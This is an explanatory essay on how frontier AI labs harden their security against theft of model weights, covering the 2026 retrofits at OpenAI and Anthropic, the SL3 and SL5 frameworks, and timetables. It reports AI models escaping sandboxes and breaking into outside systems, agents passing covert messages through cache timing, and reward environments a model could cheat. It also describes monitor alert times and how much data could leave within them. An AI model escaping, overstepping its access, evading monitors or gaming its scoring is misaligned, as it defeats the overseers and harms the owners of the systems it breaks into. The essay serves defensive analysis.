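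In September, the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The September alert is only one case, but it is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had already used its investigation to improve its monitors' detection of that kind of behavior.

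Frontier training resumed after 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the three layers of protection the company had by November. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and barriers at the edge of the network and the cloud cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get through all three.

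Even this may fall short of the air gap in the draft SL5 standard. A cluster with no route to the internet can still accept connections from researchers' office computers, which do have one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher cited in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said that physically separating data centers from the internet would require stationing research teams at sites around the world. He questioned whether the added security would be worth the cost.

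Anthropic considers complex web research hard to simulate faithfully offline and thinks isolating training infrastructure would be difficult and expensive, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées*. A stored page can't accept an order or show today's prices unless engineers build a working imitation of the site. OpenAI thinks most training doesn't need the live internet and intends to keep the block until it considers its safeguards adequate, so the block could end before anyone knows how much it reduced model quality.

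OpenAI designed these measures mainly to keep models from escaping. Many of them would also hinder a human thief, who needs an outbound connection just as an escaping model does. But a state can use methods that a sandboxed model can't, such as bribing an employee or tampering with equipment before delivery, and isolating the workloads does little to prevent either.

### What OpenAI paid

OpenAI says its stronger requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a total for either. It redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not say how many in its August 26 account. It later held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it listed among the models it delayed because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

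The most precise figure is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Its system inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the monitored models occupy 10,000 accelerators, monitoring needs the equivalent of another 2,000. By comparison, Nvidia measured an average slowdown of about 4% in its test of confidential computing.

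The 20% applies only to monitored work, so if that work takes up 30% of a lab's computing power, monitoring adds about 6% to the total. This overhead varies a lot between workloads, and the lab-wide figure will rise as OpenAI monitors more of them. In August, OpenAI extended the requirement from training and evaluation to all use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Over that combined hour, 450 gigabytes could leave at 1 gigabit per second, nearly half of the hypothetical 1-terabyte model from the earlier examples, but only 45 megabytes could leave at 100 kilobits per second. Monitoring at this speed can therefore protect weights only if the network also limits outbound data.

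### Anthropic starts before its own incidents

Anthropic began its largest retrofit in April 2026, three months before it disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three reasons for the retrofit. Anthropic's Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, its staff were using AI agents on a scale its access controls had not been built for, and new infrastructure was appearing faster than a security team of fixed size could protect it. The security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

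About 150 Anthropic product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. If all 150 engineers had stayed for three months, they would have contributed about 38 person-years of work. That is much less than Microsoft's Windows halt involved, but Anthropic is a much younger company with far less old code.

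Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members returned to their usual jobs. This gave managers a reason to finish the work and avoided a mistake the NSA had made, starting without a way to measure success. Anthropic says most teams had met their criteria by early summer, but its post doesn't list the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were.

The results include several repayments of ordinary security debt:

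- Fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.
- Computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default.
- Internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.
- Anthropic has retired old infrastructure settings and some shared internal services.

The second item suggests that at least some of Anthropic's clusters still let traffic out unless a rule blocked it, almost a year after the company activated ASL-3, with its more than 100 controls and its limit on outbound bandwidth. Blocking traffic by default requires engineers to list every connection they need, rather than only the ones they want to forbid. A company can have many controls and still run networks that are open by default, so the number of controls is a poor measure of how much security debt remains.

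In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks, tools and scoring rules it uses to train models. Engineers had been creating environments faster than reviewers could check them, and messy code had built up. The freeze lasted about a month while a team rebuilt the underlying software, and each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training. The team flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, wrong settings and scoring rules that a model could cheat. A freeze like this prevents new debt while engineers fix existing problems. However, some flawed environments remained in use because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

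On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had been running in an outside company's test environment, which the April effort had not covered and where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's internal security had not contributed to the incidents, but the company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

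Anthropic then paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to adopt rules that include checking the network settings before every evaluation.

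It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By August 31, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed human review or a better classifier. Both labs could restart most work quickly, but the rest needed individual attention, much like Google's last VPN users. The outside testers also make this harder, because a lab can order its own engineers to stop work but has to ask another company to change its systems.

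### Finding bugs is the easy part

If models can break into well-defended systems, they might also help a lab repair its own. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that tools built around the company's hacking-capable models had secured it far beyond what its staff could have done unassisted. He also said that ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product, found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and spent another hour fixing them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. Even on a small site with one owner, the repairs took about four times as long as the search.

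OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal "code red", a sprint in which more than 250 people and the company's latest models looked for vulnerabilities across more than 100 service areas. The sprint took precedence over everything except critical business operations, and teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

That number does not measure what AI contributed. OpenAI had gathered existing findings into a shared list, and teams started on urgent issues before the inventory of systems was complete, so some of the 53 may have been old problems that finally got attention. A group of 250 people could probably close many such issues in a day by older methods.

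AI agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates, and 19.5% of findings could be reproduced in a running system. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it removed the duplicates before calculating the second figure. Out of 1,000 findings, about 123 would have been reproduced if it did and 195 if it didn't. The rest were not all false alarms, because some tests could not run properly when a program or setting was missing. OpenAI had to build isolated copies of its services before agents could test anything reliably, and setting up those copies became the bottleneck.

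Agents wrote all the patches. OpenAI reports that engineers rolled back only 0.53% of fixes, which suggests that the patches rarely broke anything badly enough to be noticed. However, follow-up checks found that some fixes merged into the code were not yet running on all the company's machines, and attackers can still exploit the old version on machines without the fix. After a small trial, OpenAI expanded its checks of deployed fixes, but it had not yet let the system reopen issues automatically, because it could not always distinguish a failed fix from one that was slow to deploy.

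All these figures come from a page where OpenAI also promotes its security products and asks readers to contact its sales staff. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, has criticized Anthropic's claims about AI and security for lacking false-positive rates and comparisons with existing automated tools. OpenAI's page gives a false-positive rate of 0.81% after testing in a running system, but it has no comparison with existing tools, so a reader can't tell how many of the same flaws a conventional scanner would have found. It also omits the total number of findings and how many fixes reached every machine.

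The benefit is likely to differ between the three kinds of security debt.

| Kind of debt | What AI agents can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | Finding, reproducing and patching them | Installing fixes everywhere; waiting for suppliers |
| Missing controls | Tracing excessive permissions and unintended connections | Moving people and jobs that depend on the old access |
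| Designs that cannot support a control | Rewriting software; finding ways around its isolation | New chips, buildings and methods of research |

AI helps most with known flaws, but the list of them will grow at first because agents will find flaws that nobody had recorded. Labs also have less time to fix them. OpenAI expects defenders to keep a head start only while their models are better than the ones attackers can get, and it estimates that freely available models with hacking abilities are only a few months behind the frontier. Outside researchers have already used AI to get into internal systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

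An agent could help find missing controls. In the invented lab, it could draw the graph of effective access and find the 230 people whom the access list left out. OpenAI uses its models to look for similar problems. But somebody still has to move the researchers' jobs to an account with less access and deal with the jobs that fail. OpenAI's own retrofit suggests that this work is still slow. Although OpenAI had some of the world's best AI tools for security work, a significant number of its Astra workloads were still paused about four weeks after it discovered what its models had done.

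Design problems are the hardest to fix with AI-written patches. OpenAI's attacking agents found that they could pass messages by changing data in a processor's cache, its small fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load. Even the mathematical proofs for the seL4 kernel don't cover this type of leak, called a timing channel. A lab can put agents that must stay apart on separate processors, but it then needs more machines for the same work, however good its patch-writing model is.

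## Routes and timetables from startup-grade security to resistance against states

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly repaired systems they kept using. A lab that wants to stop a capable state could likewise harden all its existing systems in place, move its most sensitive work into a new enclave, or build a separate site with its own organization. The choice largely determines how long the job takes, because engineers can change a setting on an old cluster in a day but may need years to build a shielded building.

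| | Harden in place | New enclave | Separate site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | Nothing | The best models' weights and the jobs that read them | Weights, key research and the people who do it |
| What keeps running | Everything, with interruptions | Products, office systems and other research | The original company |
| Where it breaks | At about SL4 | When customers need the model | At its links with the original company |
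| Main cost to researchers | Repeated disruption | Guarded rooms and slower experiments | Relocation and separation from colleagues |

### Hardening everything in place

Every lab needs to do some hardening of its current systems, even if it plans to replace them, because its weights will stay there until the replacement is ready. RAND (2024) named eight urgent measures and judged that a lab could finish most of them in about a year if it made them a priority. The eight include gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hiring outside testers who can imitate realistic attackers. RAND considered confidential computing the hardest of the eight.

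RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) gives a more detailed plan. It proposes 262 controls, adapted from a catalog by the US standards agency NIST, to protect weights against organized criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed them so a lab could add them in stages within six to 12 months.

A lab would have to add about five controls a week to finish in 12 months, or ten a week to finish in six. That pace is plausible for controls that an administrator can switch on, but less so for those that change how every researcher works. Completing the list would still leave gaps in the lab's defenses against attacks that only states can mount.

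Hardening existing systems in place starts to fail at about SL4. At that level, according to RAND (2024), a lab can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most security-critical points, and may have to change how its data centers are set up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar shift in protecting research ideas, from lower security levels that mostly extend ordinary company controls to higher ones that need increasingly isolated systems and buildings.

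The building is especially hard to retrofit. In the draft SL5 standard, the walls, floor and ceiling of a protected area form a continuous barrier, with no gaps around pipes or cables. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and so are wireless devices. Racks that process protected models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping radio signal by a factor of 10 billion. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include radio protection in the area's design from the start, as far as practicable. Adding all this to a working data center would probably mean shutting it down one hall at a time.

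### Moving the most sensitive work into an enclave

An enclave lets a lab build strong protections once, in a new place, without changing how most of the company works. The lab moves the weights of its best models into the enclave, along with the jobs that read them. During the move, it has to staff and maintain two systems.

Isolation becomes a problem when the lab wants to sell the model, because customers reach it through the internet. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore keeps weights on an isolated network except when they are in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. If a lab trained and tested a model on an isolated network for six months, then served it from an ordinary data center for 18 months, the weights would have the best protection for only a quarter of that time.

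The lab could keep its strongest model for internal use and sell a weaker one. That would be a large sacrifice for most companies today, but Thiergart and colleagues are planning for a lab that is close to automating its research. They expect such a lab to earn more from using its models for internal research than from selling access to them.

Researchers would have to work in guarded rooms. The draft allows these rooms in ordinary office locations such as San Francisco, so a lab need not move everyone to a remote data center. But any computer with a network path to protected information must be inside a guarded room, which rules out logging in from home. Staff would enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and anyone without the highest level of vetting would need a continuous escort.

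The escort rule could disrupt work more than the doors. If 300 researchers need the network and 60 have passed the highest level of vetting, the other 240 can't enter alone. If one escort can watch four people, all 60 vetted researchers would spend their days escorting. The lab would therefore have to vet nearly everyone to the highest level or keep most of its researchers off the network.

### Starting again at a separate site

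A lab could go further and also move its people into a new organization with its own buildings, networks and rules, while the original company continued to work on its products. The new organization would inherit no exceptions to its rules, and its staff would accept the restrictions when they joined instead of having them imposed later.

The most ambitious published proposal, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, is for government-owned data centers run through public-private partnerships, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars.

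A separate site would still depend on the company it came from for code, data and ideas, and a thief could attack the company instead. China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter in a similar way, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). The hackers targeted less secure companies in the project and used them to reach others. The aircraft's intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion. Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

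Moving the weights also achieves little if the old company keeps a copy. If the new site reuses the old code, it inherits any trap door hidden in it. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, a lab would write its software itself or get it from an extremely reliable source. But a lab's own software would have far fewer users to find and report its flaws than popular outside software does. The amount of code is also daunting. Nevo notes that a leading lab's codebase can run to billions of lines, and he wants the defense research agency DARPA to develop tools that rewrite insecure software while keeping its functions.

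Researchers would face the most disruption here, because some would have to change employer, city or both. A lab can't force them to go, and it might lose those who refuse.

A lab can combine the routes, for example by hardening its old cluster while building an enclave. RAND generally recommends finishing one security level before investing in the next. But it advises a lab that needs to climb several levels within a few years to identify the slowest measures from the higher levels and start them in parallel.

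### What the published timetables assume

The published figures range from a few months to five years, partly because they measure different things.

| Timetable | Time | What kind of figure it is | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's most urgent measures (2024) | About a year for most | Estimate | The lab gives them priority |
| RAND's measures against the most capable attackers (2024) | Perhaps five years | Rough estimate | Somebody develops the missing hardware |
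| RAND's SL3 framework (2026) | Six to 12 months | Design goal | The lab can add controls in stages |
| SL5 Task Force: able to reach SL5 | 2028 or 2029 | Target | Labs start on long-lead items now |
| SL5 Task Force: switching to SL5 | Six months | Design goal | The long-lead items are in place |
| Nevo's national sprint | Two to three years | Proposal | The White House leads and Congress pays |

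RAND wrote that the critical measures "may take significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop, install and deploy, giving five years as an example, not a forecast. The missing measures include specialized hardware for holding weights, although RAND says it left out measures that would need novel research. RAND also thought it unclear whether anyone would do the work without being asked. If work started in mid-2024, five years would run to mid-2029.

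The SL5 Task Force's target is close to that date. The group formed in March 2025, which gives it between just under three years and just under five. Its draft leaves out many controls that do not take years to arrange, which the group promises to add in later versions. It is also an open question whether accelerators that meet the draft's requirements will be available in time. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which runs the project, gives three to six months for the switch to SL5, so even the design goal is not quite settled.

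Nevo's two to three years is the period over which he wants the White House to coordinate federal agencies, according to the web version published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. He gives no completion date for the large data centers. He would begin with a feasibility study, including a check of whether existing government and commercial sites are suitable for a retrofit. Small pilot sites would follow, able to run finished models but not to train large ones from scratch. Full-scale construction would come after that.

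The longer timetables are all connected to RAND's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nevo worked on RAND's 2024 study, the Task Force took its definition of SL5 from that study, and Ladish took his five-year figure from RAND's interim report.

No lab is known to have tested any of these timetables. A lab that started on the SL3 framework the day RAND published it could finish no earlier than late February 2027, even on the fastest schedule. Nobody can test the six-month switch to SL5 until the buildings and chips exist.

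### Why hurrying the wrong task saves nothing

An invented project shows how the parts of a timetable fit together. A lab decides in January 2027 to move its best models into an enclave and starts three tasks at once. The building takes 30 months, the protected hardware 36 and the vetting of staff 12. Moving the research then takes another 18 months and can't begin until all three tasks are complete. The total is

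max(30, 36, 12) + 18 = 54 months,

so the lab finishes in mid-2031. The hardware and the move form the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. Speeding up any other task has no effect.

| Change to the plan | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 54 months |
| Halve the vetting to 6 months | 54 months |
| Halve the building work to 15 months | 54 months |
| Cut the hardware to 24 months | 48 months |
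| Halve the move to 9 months | 45 months |
| Start vetting only when the building is finished | 60 months |
| Have all three tasks finished before deciding | 18 months |

Getting the hardware a year sooner saves only six months, because the lab then has to wait for the building. Vetting can slip by two years before it delays the project. Starting it immediately would waste effort, because the draft SL5 standard calls for rescreening the most trusted staff every 13 months. People who passed in month 12 would need another check in month 25, almost a year before the hardware arrived.

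The plan is also easily delayed, because the move has to wait until all three tasks are finished. If each task has an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all three do is about 51%.

A lab that already has its building, chips and vetted staff would need 18 months instead of 54, which is why it makes sense to start long-lead items early. Eighteen months is still three times the Task Force's goal of six. To meet that goal, a lab would have to do much of the move in advance, for example by testing its jobs in a simulator like Google's. Even with that preparation, Google took up to a year to move half its devices, so six months is ambitious for a lab's most complicated work.

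### Are the labs far off course?

Ladish argued in February 2024 that AI companies were not on track to protect their weights from states. He guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart gave almost the same estimate. If both were right, the labs' security had hardly improved in 15 months, though two people's impressions are not a precise measure.

Ladish's main argument was that companies had enough incentive to reach SL3, and some perhaps SL4, but not SL5, which he guessed would take about a third of an AI company's budget. If two competing labs each had $30 billion and one spent a third of it on security, that lab would have $20 billion left for everything else. Its competitor would have 50% more, so even a well-meaning lab might hesitate to go first.

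Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Lock Down the Labs* (2024) gave a harsher estimate, putting the labs near the bottom of the scale. The spending and work stoppages of 2026 have made that estimate look dated, but the incentive problem remains.

Ladish was more hopeful about the engineering. He considered the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety because it needs no new fundamental science, and he noted that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people. But he said he didn't know enough to judge whether five years was right, and invited his audience to prove it wrong. His talk is therefore better support for the claim that commercial interests would not lead labs to SL5 than for any particular date.

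### Is a prepared option enough?

The Task Force and Nevo think a lab can prepare for the highest level without adopting it yet. Nevo argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress, because a lab or the government can wait to use them until a model is important enough. Preparing still means paying for buildings and protected chips before anyone knows whether they will be needed, but it avoids imposing the strictest rules on researchers years too early.

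The option to switch to SL5 is useful only if the lab exercises it in time. Switching would disrupt the lab for months just as its research was about to speed up, when it would have most to lose by falling behind a competitor. Nevo leaves open whether adoption would be voluntary, rewarded or compulsory. A published trigger, such as a test result that obliges the lab to begin the switch, would help, but it would have to come early enough. If the test shows that a model already needs SL5 and the switch takes six months, the model is exposed for those six months.

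The more serious objection is that the weights could be stolen during the wait. If a foreign intelligence service copies them the week before the switch, the enclave protects only later models. Nevo suggests using the pilot sites in an emergency to house models that prove critical to protect after they have been trained. This would shorten the time those models are exposed, but it would not help if their weights had already been stolen.

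Preparation still makes sense despite these objections, since a lab without the option to switch would be exposed for much longer. But the objections suggest that a lab should harden its existing systems while it prepares, and practice the switch with a small team before it has to move everyone.

### What only a government can supply

AI labs cannot buy everything they need to resist attacks by states. RAND's 2024 study concluded that achieving all the SL5 measures would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo goes further and thinks a highly secure AI data center is unlikely to be built without US government support.

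- The US government has kept some of its tamper-resistant technology secret. Nevo wants agencies to release or license it.
- Intelligence agencies can warn a lab that a particular foreign service is targeting it.
- Nevo wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months as a test, using software flaws that nobody has published as well as physical break-ins.

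Commercial testers could not easily imitate an attack of that kind.

The draft SL5 standard lets the lab's own security chief certify the building, but a chief whose employer needs it open by a certain date is not neutral. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

Government ownership would not necessarily make a site safe. The F-35 was a government project, and OPM and the NSA struggled to repair their own networks. Nevo's sprint would also need several departments and agencies to cooperate on a demanding schedule, and federal technology projects have often failed at this. The case for a government providing things that only it has is stronger than the case for it running the site.

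### Can a system that people use be secure?

Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a lab cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on outbound data, which some called highly useful and easy to live with and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

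To address the problem of usability, RAND proposes a new device modeled on the hardware security modules that banks and other companies use for secret keys. These modules calculate with a key but never output it. The AI version would take in encrypted weights, decrypt them internally, accept a prompt and return an answer. It would have no command for reading out the weights, so a thief who took over the surrounding server could use the model but not copy it.

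This would protect the weights better than the model's abilities, because a thief could collect many answers and train another model to imitate them. It would also make faults harder to repair. RAND's SL5 benchmark puts security well ahead of availability. For example, it bars engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to investigate a critical failure in a product. If that rule lengthened one outage a year from two hours to two days, availability would fall from 99.98% to about 99.45%. A research team could probably tolerate that, but a hospital that relied on the model might not be able to.

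Protection can still be useful even if the doubters are right that nobody can make a widely used system proof against the most capable states. Ladish thinks advanced states can break into almost any target, but that doing so is expensive, so they have to choose. If a lab makes itself more expensive to attack, most of them may choose other targets. This helps less against a state that makes the lab its top target, which Ladish considers realistic for the leading AI companies.

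### The labs' own dates for automated research

Two leading labs expect to automate AI research, the stage the Task Force is preparing for, within a few years. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a target of March 2028 for automated researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own next generation.

Counting back from March 2028 shows when a lab would have to decide in order to have its enclave ready.

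| Time from decision to a working enclave | Latest date to decide |
|---|---|
| 54 months, starting with nothing | September 2023 |
| 18 months, with buildings, chips and vetted staff ready | September 2026 |
| 6 months, the Task Force's goal | September 2027 |

Only the six-month switch still leaves time, and only if the buildings and chips are ready by September 2027, which is earlier than the Task Force's own target. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

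The labs' dates are forecasts, and companies that need investors have a reason to be optimistic. But a modest delay would not solve the problem, because even if March 2028 became March 2031, a lab starting with nothing would still have had to decide by September 2026. A system that can do a researcher's work may also arrive well before research becomes fully automatic.

Hardening fits the labs' target dates better. A lab that started implementing RAND's SL3 framework in January 2027 and followed the slower schedule would finish in January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target. It could then probably stop criminals and disgruntled employees from stealing its model, but the Task Force thinks a lab should protect such a model from the world's most capable states.
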